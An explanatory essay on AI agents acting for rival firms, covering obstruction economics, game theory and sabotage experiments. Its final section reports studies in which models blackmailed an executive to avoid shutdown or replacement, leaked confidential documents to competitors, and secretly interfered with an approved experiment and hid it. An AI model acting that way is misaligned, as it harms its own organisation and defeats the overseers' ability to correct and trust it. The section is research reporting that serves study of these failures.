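# AI agents competing for rival firms: obstruction, sabotage and escalation

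## What does it mean for AI agents to compete for rival firms?

AI agents compete for rival firms when companies that sell to the same customers each delegate part of their business to an AI system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a working definition of an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. These tools distinguish it from a chatbot that only returns text.

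Suppose two firms, A and B, both sell temperature sensors to hospitals. Each has an agent that buys parts, sets prices, writes the firm's legal letters and maintains its software. Firm A is its agent's principal, the term *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses for the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent's tools are a company email account, a payment account with a spending limit, A's price list and A's code. Its objective is whatever A has told or trained it to achieve, such as "raise our share of the hospital market this year". A's managers also want lasting profit, good relations with suppliers and no trouble with the regulator, but the agent may give these goals little weight unless somebody writes them into the objective.

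### Competition, obstruction and sabotage

Almost anything A's agent does to win customers harms B. If A releases a sensor whose battery lasts twice as long, B loses orders, but nobody would call that foul play. Harm to the rival therefore cannot distinguish fair means from unfair ones. The source of A's gain is a better test. A gains from the longer battery life because hospitals prefer it, and B's factory runs as before.

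Obstruction is action that benefits the actor by making a rival's work more expensive, slower or worse. Suppose both sensors need the same chip, and A's agent buys the whole quarter's supply and leaves most of it in a warehouse. A has no use for the spare chips, but it benefits because B cannot build its sensor. Sabotage is obstruction that directly damages or disables a rival's work, tools or systems, as when A's agent corrupts B's calibration data or floods B's ordering page until it fails.

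A rough test follows from the definition. An action is ordinary competition if A would still have reason to take it even if it had no effect on B's costs, speed or quality. The test is based on what A gains and doesn't require judging intent. This suits software, since, as Hammond and colleagues point out, intent is hard to ascribe to the simpler trading algorithms.

Lawsuits are a hard case for the test. Suppose B has copied a circuit on which A holds a patent. A's suit will cost B legal fees and delay it by months, but A would sue for the damages even if the case took none of B's time, so the suit is not obstruction. A baseless suit that A expects to lose is obstruction, because it helps A only by adding to B's legal bills and making B's customers nervous. A well-founded request for a court order that stops B's sales also counts as obstruction, since its whole value to A lies in stopping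 B. Yet patent law exists partly to give A that power, and many people would think the request legitimate. The definition describes only where a gain comes from, so an act that meets it may still be legal and may not be wrong.

Prices are no easier. A may charge less because its parts have become cheaper, which is competition of the plainest sort. It may also sell below cost to B's main customers, a plan that makes sense only if B gives up and A can then raise the price again. The number on the price list can be the same in both cases. Telling them apart takes knowledge of A's costs and of what A expected to happen next. (With an agent, the instructions and the log of its steps may at least exist in writing.)

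Some harm to others is only a side effect. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The restaurants lose money, but the user gains nothing from their loss. If a competing restaurant's agent made the same bookings to keep the tables empty, that would be obstruction.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

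Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for describing these situations. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, according to that player's own objective. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

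The numbers in the table below are invented. Each firm either spends its budget on a better sensor (builds) or spends part of it on hindering the other firm (obstructs).

| | B builds | B obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| **A obstructs** | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If B builds, A gets 10 from building and 12 from obstructing. If B obstructs, A gets 4 from building and 6 from obstructing. A does better by obstructing in either case, and the same holds for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to obstruct and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

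The result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for obstructing a firm that builds fell from 12 to 9, perhaps because courts sometimes award costs, building would become the best response to building, while obstructing would remain the best response to obstructing. The game would then have two equilibria, one peaceful and one hostile, and the firms' expectations of each other would determine which one they reach.

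In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Hammond and colleagues use the slightly broader term "constant-sum" for games in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. The game in the table is mixed-motive, because the firms compete for customers but both benefit from avoiding mutual waste. Its payoffs add up to 20, 16 or 12 depending on the outcome, so it is neither zero-sum nor constant-sum. Hammond and colleagues hold that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive.

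A badly chosen objective can hide the overlap in the firms' interests. Suppose each firm gives its agent a relative objective, which is to maximise the firm's lead over its rival instead of its profit. The rival's loss then counts as a gain. In the original table, A's lead is 0 if both build or both obstruct, 8 if only A obstructs, and minus 8 if only B does. The agents now play a zero-sum game in which mutual obstruction scores the same as mutual building, even though it still leaves each firm 4 worse off.

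### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI. They sort the failures of groups of agents into three kinds, based on the agents' objectives and whether cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination arises when agents have the same objective and still fail to achieve it together. To show this, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path for an ambulance in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, though neither agent stood to gain from blocking it. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is old by 2026 standards, but the clash of conventions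 doesn't depend on weak models.

Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives fail to cooperate. More exactly, it is any outcome of a mixed-motive game that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Legal disputes and wars are the classic examples. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when sellers jointly keep prices up at their customers' expense.

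Miscoordination in the strict sense requires agents to have identical preferences over outcomes. Hammond and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where two agents want the same prize and only one can win it, as when A's and B's agents compete for a hospital's sensor order. Rival firms' agents therefore fall mainly under conflict and collusion, though A's own purchasing and pricing agents could well miscoordinate with each other.

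Mutual obstruction is plainly conflict, because each firm gets 6 when both could have had 10. One-sided obstruction is harder to classify. A gets 12 and B gets 4, and no other cell of the table makes B better off without making A worse off, so the outcome is on the frontier. It falls short of the frontier only if the firms can pay each other. B could then offer A a settlement of 3 to go back to building, which would leave A with 13 and B with 7.

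Collusion complicates any remedy, so making rival agents more cooperative across the board would be a poor goal for designers. Hospitals benefit if the two agents learn not to file baseless lawsuits against each other, but they pay more if the agents also learn not to compete on price. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, which widely adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. In markets with two competitors, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28%.

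*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that shared standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, because every agent involved wants the problem solved. Conflict and collusion, however, arise because some action benefits an individual agent, and the paper concludes that under certain conditions agents will "inevitably gravitate" towards such actions whatever their safety training. This conclusion is too strong because it treats an agent as a maximiser of a fixed utility function, and how closely a language-model agent resembles one needs to be tested by experiment. Hammond and colleagues make the more modest claim that two agents can each serve their own principal faithfully and still end up in conflict, because the principals' interests diverge. They add that greater capability should tend to reduce miscoordination but may make the results of conflict and collusion worse.

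### How much business agents run in 2026

Some organisations already give their agents some of the powers that A and B gave theirs. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 senior leaders, 41% reported that their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents initiated financial transactions at 21% of the organisations and signed and executed contracts at 19%. These shares are probably higher than those for businesses in general, because EY surveyed only organisations that already use agents, relied on leaders' own accounts of what their agents do, and sells advice on the subject.

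Other surveys give very different results. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms restrict agents to looking up information. Sostav.ru's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (2026), a Russian trade report, finds that only 10% of companies let agents make decisions without human involvement. Yet in Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), more than half of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies describe AI that acts within defined rules without routine review, or that completes whole processes without approval. Much of the difference probably comes from what the surveys asked. Acting "within defined rules" can describe a simple chatbot, and the last survey counted chatbots and process automation as well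 as agents.

Records of actual use show that people are still involved in much of what agents do. Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls, which are single actions by agents using its models, from late 2025 and early 2026. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while sales, finance and e-commerce made up a few percent each. The data cover only one provider, and Anthropic's own model classified the calls. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) similarly found that 68% of deployed agents take fewer than ten steps before a person has to intervene.

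Some survey evidence suggests that companies are becoming less willing to let agents act freely. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on companies with autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live software based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Part of such a large drop in one month may be due to differences in who answered the survey.

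Purchasing agents commonly act within limits that people set. Agents on Amazon's AWS Marketplace, an online store for business software, search, compare and buy within a company's budget and permitted categories, and pass some purchases to a person for approval, according to UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement*. A few ventures give agents much more control. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes shops and cafés that the start-up Andon Labs runs, by its founder's account, with no human decision-makers. A lead agent directs others that handle procurement, logistics and customers. At one café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, held the telephone interviews and made the job offer. Andon Labs remains the legal employer of the staff at its San Francisco shop. Firms like A and B, where one agent is in charge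 of purchasing, prices, lawyers' letters and code, are ahead of ordinary practice, though agents already do each of these tasks.

### What agents may change

Human managers obstructed their rivals long before AI agents existed. Agents might change this behavior in several ways. These are all hypotheses that can be tested in experiments, such as those with simulated vending firms or with agents on a shared server.

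The most obvious difference is how much work each action takes. A lawyer needs hours to write a letter alleging patent infringement and an agent needs minutes, so firms may start sending complaints that weren't worth the effort before. 鲍 reports a similar change in purchasing in *企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. Vladimir Keil, who heads a company that sells purchasing agents and so has an interest in the claim, claims that large firms used to leave bills under $50,000 unchallenged for lack of staff and that agents now haggle over them. But a baseless letter also does B less damage if B's agent can answer it in minutes.

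The faster a conflict moves, the less time a manager has to notice it and stop it. Hammond and colleagues expect that delegation to agents could increase both the speed and the scale of conflict. As long as most agents stop after a few steps for a person's approval, that person controls how fast a conflict can move. Hammond and colleagues also note that AI systems could search a wider range of settlements than human negotiators do, monitor agreements and act as mediators.

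An agent might also take many actions against a rival at once. In a press release, Vertice (2026) advertises a negotiating agent that can conduct an unlimited number of software negotiations simultaneously. A firm with that capacity could in principle dispute all of a rival's contracts in the same week. But Lichtenberg describes a small trial in which an Andon Labs agent struggled with dozens of simultaneous requests from about 25 Fortune journalists. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then bought everything the night before the event.

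The least familiar difference is that A and B may rent the same model from the same developer, making their agents near-copies of each other. Some decision theorists argue that a player facing a near-copy should expect it to make the same choice, and should therefore hold back from aggression, since attacking would be evidence that the other side is about to attack too. If agents reason this way, their similarity could keep them from attacking each other. It could also help them settle on high prices without communicating. And if one agent mistook a routine letter for a threat, the other would probably misread the reply in the same way.

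## When does it pay to obstruct a rival?

A profits from buying up the chips B needs only if B then makes fewer sensors, so that A can sell more of its own or charge more for them. Whether obstruction is worthwhile depends on how much B cuts production, how much of the lost supply A can replace, and how much A spends on it.

### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call the strategy raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, or selling below cost to drive a rival out. A predator loses money from the first day, and a large one loses it faster than its smaller victim. The predator recovers the loss only if the rival leaves and stays away. Higher costs, by contrast, make the rival cut its output, so the obstructor can raise its price or its market share straight away, even if the rival stays in the market.

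Obstruction may also cost the obstructor very little. Salop and Scheffman mention a compulsory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing to meet. Low cost and quick profit make a threat to obstruct credible, because the firm would gain by carrying it out, whereas a rival could more easily doubt a threat to sell at a loss for two years.

The cost of obstruction is sometimes easy to see. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) recounts how John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company in the 1890s, employed salesmen to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel the orders they had just placed. These men didn't have to sell anything, so the company paid their wages purely for obstruction.

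In other cases the obstructor's own costs rise along with its rivals'. A large American coal producer allegedly encouraged the miners' union to push up wages across the whole industry. The big firms used more machinery and less labour than their small competitors, so the wage agreement hurt the small firms more. Salop and Scheffman show that such a strategy is profitable if, at the obstructor's present output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. This is more likely when customers have no good substitute for the product, since the price then rises further when rivals cut back.

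### A worked example

Suppose firms A and B make identical sensors, and each decides how many to produce without knowing the other's decision. The price is 100 minus the total number they make, and each sensor costs 10 to produce. If A makes *a* units and B makes *b*, A's profit is *a* × (90 − *a* − *b*). A's best response to B is to make 45 − *b*/2 units, and B's best response to A is to make 45 − *a*/2. Both firms are making their best responses only when each produces 30 units. The price is then 40, so each firm makes a profit of 30 per sensor, or 900 in total.

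Now suppose A's agent obstructs B and raises B's unit cost to 25, perhaps by forcing B to use a more expensive chip supplier. B's best response falls to 37.5 − *a*/2. If A kept making 30 sensors, B would make 22.5, the price would rise to 47.5, and A would earn 1,125. But A can earn more by increasing its output when B cuts back, and B then cuts back a little further. They settle at 35 sensors for A and 20 for B, with a price of 45. A earns 35 × 35 = 1,225, and B earns 20 × 20 = 400.

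Hospitals lose as well, because total output falls from 60 to 55. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 1,800 to 1,512.5. A's gain of 325 thus costs B 500 and the hospitals 287.5. (Some of B's loss may be somebody else's gain, such as the chip dealer's.)

Predatory pricing looks much less attractive in the same market. To make B stop selling, A would have to hold the price at 10 or below. At 10, A would give up its entire profit of 900 for as long as it kept the price there. At 5, customers would want 95 sensors, and A would lose 475 if it supplied them all. If B left for good, A could make 45 sensors, sell them at 55 and earn 2,025. That is more than 1,225, but A has to give up profit first, and B may come back once the price rises.

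The result depends on the kind of cost that A imposes. As Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, the traditional theory concerns variable costs, which rise with each unit produced. If A instead imposed a legal bill of 500 on B, B's cost of making one more sensor would not change, so B would still make 30 sensors and A would still earn 900. The bill would help A only if it drove B out of the market or made B cancel something, such as the development of its next sensor. An obstructor that only drains its rival's cash may therefore gain much less than the rival loses.

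### When both firms can obstruct

B's agent can do the same to A. If both succeed, each firm has a unit cost of 25, makes 25 sensors and earns 625 − F, where F is what a firm spends on obstruction. If B does not obstruct, A earns 900 without obstructing and 1,225 − F by obstructing, so obstruction pays if F is below 325. If B does obstruct, A earns 400 without obstructing and 625 − F by obstructing, so obstruction pays if F is below 225.

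With F at 100, the payoffs are these:

| | B does not obstruct | B obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not obstruct** | A 900, B 900 | A 400, B 1,125 |
| **A obstructs** | A 1,125, B 400 | A 525, B 525 |

When F is below 225, obstruction is each firm's best choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if obstruction were free, each firm would earn 625 when both obstruct, instead of the 900 it would earn if neither did.

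When F is between 225 and 325, obstruction pays only against a rival who doesn't obstruct. If F is 275, a lone obstructor earns 950 and its victim 400, but the victim would earn only 350 if it retaliated. There are then two stable outcomes, in each of which one firm obstructs and the other puts up with it. Moving first is a large advantage, because once one firm has visibly committed to obstruction, the other earns more by not retaliating. If neither can move first, each may choose at random whether to obstruct. At F = 275, obstructing with a probability of one half is a best response to a rival who does the same, and each firm then earns 650 on average.

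Above 325, obstruction never pays and both firms keep their 900.

Cheaper obstruction can therefore make both firms poorer. If F falls from 350 to 100, each firm's profit falls from 900 to 525. A quick defence reduces the gain from obstruction. If B's agent found another supplier soon enough to limit the rise in B's unit cost to 5, A would gain only about 103 before expenses, and almost nothing after paying an F of 100.

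The example is simpler than real markets. It has two identical firms, one round of decisions and no uncertainty about costs, and both firms care only about their own profit, which an agent's objective may not reflect. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) uses a more general model in which some of these results can change. The price may fall if the obstructed firms become more responsive to price changes. Society may gain if the obstructed firm was an inefficient producer. The obstructor doesn't need to be large enough to set the market price, because a small firm also benefits when its rivals' higher costs push that price up. Where new firms can't enter, raising rivals' costs can increase the rivals' own profits, and Salop and Scheffman think "collusive" might then be a better word for the strategy than "predatory".

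### Tournaments

A gains from B's trouble through the price of sensors in the worked example, but in a tournament it gains because it has to finish ahead of B. Suppose a hospital group tests both firms' sensors and gives its whole order to the firm with the higher score. Lowering B's score by a point then helps A as much as raising its own score by a point.

Economists have mostly studied tournaments inside firms, where employees compete for a promotion or a bonus. They use "sabotage" broadly, for any act that takes effort or resources and damages a competitor's performance or chance of winning. Both withholding information from a colleague and destroying the colleague's tools count.

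*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) explains why employers might want to keep pay differences small. A contestant's expected reward is the loser's reward plus the chance of winning multiplied by the gap between the two rewards. Both effort and sabotage improve that chance, and a sensible contestant increases each until the burden of doing a little more equals the expected gain. A wider gap makes a better chance of winning more valuable, so effort and sabotage rise together. Lazear concludes that some narrowing of pay is efficient among workers whom the employer compares with each other, because it reduces sabotage, although it also reduces effort.

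Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, quantified this argument and tested it. In their model, three workers compete for one winner's prize. A worker's output is effort plus luck, minus the sabotage of the other two. Luck is equally likely to be anywhere from −60 to +60, so if all three behave alike, one more unit of effort or sabotage raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120. Effort *e* costs the worker *e*²/70 and sabotage *s* costs *s*²/20. The worker increases each until the cost of one more unit equals the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes divided by 120, which gives an effort of 7/24 of the gap and sabotage of 1/12 of it. With a gap of 192, each worker should choose 56 units of effort and 16 of sabotage. The other two workers' sabotage then destroys 32 of each worker's 56 units, and everyone still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

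For the experiment, the researchers divided 336 German students into groups of four, each with one employer and three workers. The groups stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round the employer chose the total wages and the prize gap, and the workers then chose their effort and sabotage. The instructions in the main version used neutral words and never mentioned sabotage.

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, as Lazear's theory predicts, but less steeply. Each additional unit of prize gap raised effort by 0.110 and sabotage by 0.041, against predictions of 0.292 and 0.083. In the neutral version, workers on equal fixed pay chose an average effort of 24.9 and sabotage of 5.7. With unequal prizes, effort rose to 37.9 and sabotage to 11.0, but output rose only from 13.6 to 16.0 because sabotage cancelled most of the extra effort. Workers on fixed pay sabotaged each other even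 though they paid to do so and gained nothing.

Two changes to the experiment reduced sabotage. When the instructions described a workplace and called the act "sabotage", average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. In rounds with a prize at stake, however, it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be chance. Letting all four members of a group exchange messages reduced average sabotage more, to 4.4, and more than doubled output, largely because the groups settled on high, equal wages. The direct effect of communication on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when nobody had any future cooperation to protect.

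People may also work less because they expect sabotage. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had 160 students, in groups of eight, address letters by hand and stuff them into envelopes for half an hour. One set of students earned a dollar for each envelope, adjusted for quality. A second set could also win a $25 bonus for the highest output in their group. A third set had the same bonus, but their reports of each other's output and quality counted towards pay, so they could cheat a rival by undercounting. A postal worker later checked all the envelopes.

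The bonus alone raised average production from 13.7 envelopes to 14.8. When students could also undercount each other's output, production fell to 12.3, below the level with no bonus. Students did undercount, crediting their competitors with an average of 7.6 envelopes, while the postal worker credited them with 9.6 after adjusting for quality. Nobody had destroyed any envelopes, so production fell because students chose to do less. Only 60% of them expected an honest count, and once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for these expectations, the drop in quality-adjusted output disappeared. This suggests that a rival's reputation for obstruction could discourage a firm from investing before any obstruction takes place.

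Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce because saboteurs hide what they do, but sport provides some. A study by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, summarised by Chowdhury and Gürtler, found that when Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three, teams fielded more attackers but also more defenders, and committed more fouls. This pattern agrees with the experiments, although fouls and extra defenders are rough measures of sabotage, since defending is also an ordinary part of the game.

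With three or more contestants, the strongest usually attracts the most sabotage, because it is the main obstacle to the others winning. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite experiments in which players who led before the final round were sabotaged the most. Players who expected this held back early on to avoid taking the lead. A firm with a clearly better sensor might likewise have reason to keep quiet about it until the hospital has placed its order.

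All this evidence comes from people, mostly students playing for small sums. It shows that the incentive to obstruct a rival is real, but that people respond to it less sharply than a pure profit-maximiser would. Whether AI agents respond more or less sharply than people needs to be tested separately.

### What weakens the incentive

In a crowded market, a firm that obstructs a rival shares the benefit with firms that have paid nothing. Suppose five firms sell sensors in the worked example instead of two. Each makes 15 units and earns 225. If A raises B's unit cost by 15, A's profit rises by about 81, compared with 325 when B was its only rival. The other three firms also gain about 81 each. With F at 100, A would lose money by obstructing B and would do better if another firm did it.

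Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the same argument for tournaments to Konrad (2000). More effort improves a contestant's position against every opponent, while sabotaging one opponent helps only against that one, so contestants in a large field have more reason to choose effort. This no longer holds if a single act can harm every rival at once. If A could raise the unit cost of all four rivals by 15, its profit would rise by 400, more than it would in the market with two firms. In an experiment where each act of sabotage hit all opponents, the number of contestants did not affect how much people sabotaged. A crowded market would therefore do much less to restrain an agent that could file complaints against four rivals as easily as against one.

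Obstructing a rival can reduce the obstructor's profits from trading with it. Suppose A also sells B a component and makes a profit of 5 on each one. When obstruction cuts B's output from 30 to 20, A loses 50 in component profits. At an F of 300, this turns a gain of 25 into a loss of 25. Such losses don't always deter obstruction. Salop and Scheffman describe firms that supply their own competitors and accept lower profits as suppliers because their profits from final customers rise by more.

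Detection can bring a penalty, so the obstructor has to count the expected penalty as part of F. A 2009 rule change in judo provides a small natural test. The sport penalises certain moves meant to hinder an opponent's attack, but the change let each fighter make one such move without a penalty. Chowdhury and Gürtler, citing a study by Balafoutas and colleagues, report that fighters made more of these moves at the 2009 world championships than at the 2007 championships.

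Victims can also retaliate. With F at 100, A gains 225 in a period when only A obstructs, but is 375 worse off than under peace in each period when both do. Contestants in laboratory experiments do retaliate, and Chowdhury and Gürtler cite studies in which the prospect of retaliation deterred sabotage. This deterrent can work only if the victim can identify the saboteur and the two will compete again. A firm that can obstruct anonymously avoids the risk of retaliation, but it may have to spend more to hide what it does.

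## How can an agent told to succeed end up obstructing a rival?

In the worked example, an agent that pursued only A's profit would obstruct B whenever obstruction cost less than 325. But a firm may instead tell its agent to sell as much as possible, to beat a named rival or to win a particular order, and such objectives can make the agent more willing to obstruct. Training can have a similar effect without anyone writing an instruction. (Agents can also harm each other without any hostile objective, if one of them mistakes a routine action for an attack.)

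### Objectives chosen to influence a rival

A firm's owner can sometimes earn more by giving an agent an objective that differs from the owner's own. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers described the idea in 1985. Two 1987 papers, Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, modelled owners who choose what to reward their managers for. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners who care only about profit choose their managers' incentives. The managers then compete, knowing each other's incentives.

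Fershtman and Judd let the owner reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. A bonus for each unit sold has the same effect in the sensor market and is easier to calculate. Suppose A's owner adds a bonus of *s* per sensor to the agent's score. The agent then acts as if each sensor cost 10 − *s* to make instead of 10, and its best response to B rises from 45 − *b*/2 to 45 + *s*/2 − *b*/2. B's agent predicts that A will now produce more, so it produces less.

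If B's agent has no bonus, the best bonus for A is 22.5. A makes 45 sensors, B cuts its output from 30 to 22.5, and the price falls from 40 to 32.5. A's profit rises from 900 to about 1,013, while B's falls to about 506. The bonus costs A nothing because an AI agent's bonus is only a number in a score. With a human manager, the owner can offset the bonus by reducing the fixed salary.

B's owner can do the same. A bonus of 18 at both firms is the only combination where neither owner can gain by changing their own bonus. Each firm then makes 36 sensors, the price is 28, and each firm's profit falls from 900 to 648. But an owner who dropped the bonus while the other kept it would earn only 576. The hospitals benefit because they get 72 sensors instead of 60 and pay less for each.

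Making more sensors is ordinary competition, but the bonus also makes obstruction more attractive to the agent. Suppose both agents have a bonus of 18, and A's agent can raise B's unit cost from 10 to 25. Doing so raises A's output to 41 and lowers B's to 26. A's profit rises by 295, but the agent's score rises by 385 because it includes the bonus on the extra sales. If obstruction costs 340, the agent will go ahead and A will lose 45.

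The bonus helps A only if B's side knows about it. If B's agent didn't know about A's bonus of 22.5 and kept making 30 sensors, A would make about 41 and earn about 773, less than the 900 it would earn with no bonus. Fershtman and Judd think it reasonable to assume that managers know each other's incentives, because contracts last a long time, managers would learn the incentives by competing repeatedly, and each owner wants the other side to know. These arguments are weaker for AI agents, because a firm can keep an agent's instructions private and rewrite them in minutes. A's owner would need to show B that the bonus was real and would stay in place.

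How aggressive an owner wants an agent to be also depends on the kind of competition. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that each owner wants a manager who keeps the price high, because this encourages the rival to raise its price too. Sklivas finds that delegation makes price competition more like collusion and quantity competition more like perfect competition. An owner competing on price may therefore choose an objective that makes its agent less aggressive.

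### Objectives that count a rival's loss as a gain

If firm A tells its agent to "beat B", the agent's score depends partly on firm B's results. Firms have long given people similar targets. *Organizational design* (2010) notes that pay schemes often compare managers with competitors. It counts market-share targets as one such scheme, because a firm's share depends on its rivals' sales as well as its own.

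Suppose the agent's score is A's profit minus *w* times B's profit, where *w* is the weight on the rival's result. In the worked example, obstruction added 325 to A's profit and took 500 from B's, so with the same outputs it raises the agent's score by 325 + 500*w*. If *w* is 1, the agent would spend up to 825 on obstruction that brings A only 325.

The outputs would change too. If both agents had a *w* of 1, each would make 45 sensors, the price would fall to 10 and neither firm would make a profit. Raising B's unit cost to 25 would then improve the score of A's agent by about 619, still far more than 325.

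A relative objective also rewards harm to a rival that brings the firm no profit. The legal bill of 500 in the earlier example left A's profit unchanged at 900, but with a *w* of 0.5 it raises the objective of A's agent by 250.

Retaliation also becomes more attractive. When obstruction costs 275, retaliating lowers the victim's profit from 400 to 350 and the obstructor's from 950 to 350, so a victim interested only in its own profit does not retaliate. With a *w* of only 0.1, the victim's score is 315 if it retaliates and 305 if it doesn't, so it retaliates and both firms earn less.

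Managers are unlikely to write a value for *w* into a prompt, so researchers have to measure how strongly an agent responds to "beat B". People may put some weight on a rival's loss even without such an instruction, which would explain why workers on fixed pay sabotaged each other in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment.

### Objectives that leave limits unstated

A sales manager told to "raise our share of the hospital market this year" will assume many unstated limits, such as not threatening a rival's engineers. An AI agent has to get these limits from its training. If that training covers the situation poorly, the agent may treat anyone who stands in the way of the target as an obstacle to remove.

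The best-known evidence on this question concerns agents acting against people in their own organisation. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which an agent harms the organisation it works for to pursue a goal or avoid replacement. The experiments did not set rival firms' agents against each other, so they are only indirect evidence about how agents obstruct rivals.

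Researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model acted as an agent at a fictional company and could read and send email. In one scenario, the researchers gave each model the goal of serving American interests. The model then learned from the emails that the company had changed direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

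The researchers also tested goal conflict and the threat of replacement separately. According to VentureBeat, either was enough to produce harmful behaviour. In a scenario at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when the company's plans conflicted with their goals, even without any threat of replacement. NDTV reports that the harmful acts included leaking sensitive information to competitors. Such leaks could help a rival at the expense of the agent's own firm.

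*I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises the blackmail results as agents defending the goal of their earlier deployment. That explanation doesn't cover every case. In one version, the agent learned that its replacement would be a newer model with the same goal, and some models still blackmailed the executive. An agent concerned only with its assigned goal would have had little reason to resist. (Some experiments on competing agents use similar pressure by telling them that the loser will be shut down.)

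An agent can break limits it has been given, so unstated limits don't fully explain the behavior either. VentureBeat reports that when the researchers told a model not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96% of runs to 37%.

### What changed by 2026

Anthropic later investigated why its own models had behaved this way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behavior largely to a gap in safety training. At the time of Claude 4, almost all of that training used conversations in which the model had no tools. They suggest that when a model was in an unfamiliar situation with email and a threatening executive, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

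To find a remedy, Kutasov and colleagues created thousands of scenarios in which an agent had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Some gave the agent a chance to sabotage a competing AI's work. In one transcript, an agent that assessed damaged boats was being compared with a rival system, NeptunAI, and the winner would handle all repairs in the region. Staff emails suggested tampering with NeptunAI. The agent refused, saying that sabotage would compromise its integrity.

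This is very close to the tournament between A and B, but it doesn't show how often models would sabotage a rival, because Kutasov and colleagues kept only transcripts in which the agent behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced its average rate of misconduct, in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included the model's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well.

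The advice conversations also improved behaviour in a broader set of tests, which matters because a model can learn not to blackmail without learning much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee safety in other situations. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent that refuses to blackmail its manager will also refuse to sabotage a competitor.

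*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by Anthropic and outside researchers that looked for failures in newer models. The researchers ran each model 20 times in each main scenario. In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objected on ethical grounds to an experiment that its managers had approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did, although many interfered openly without permission.

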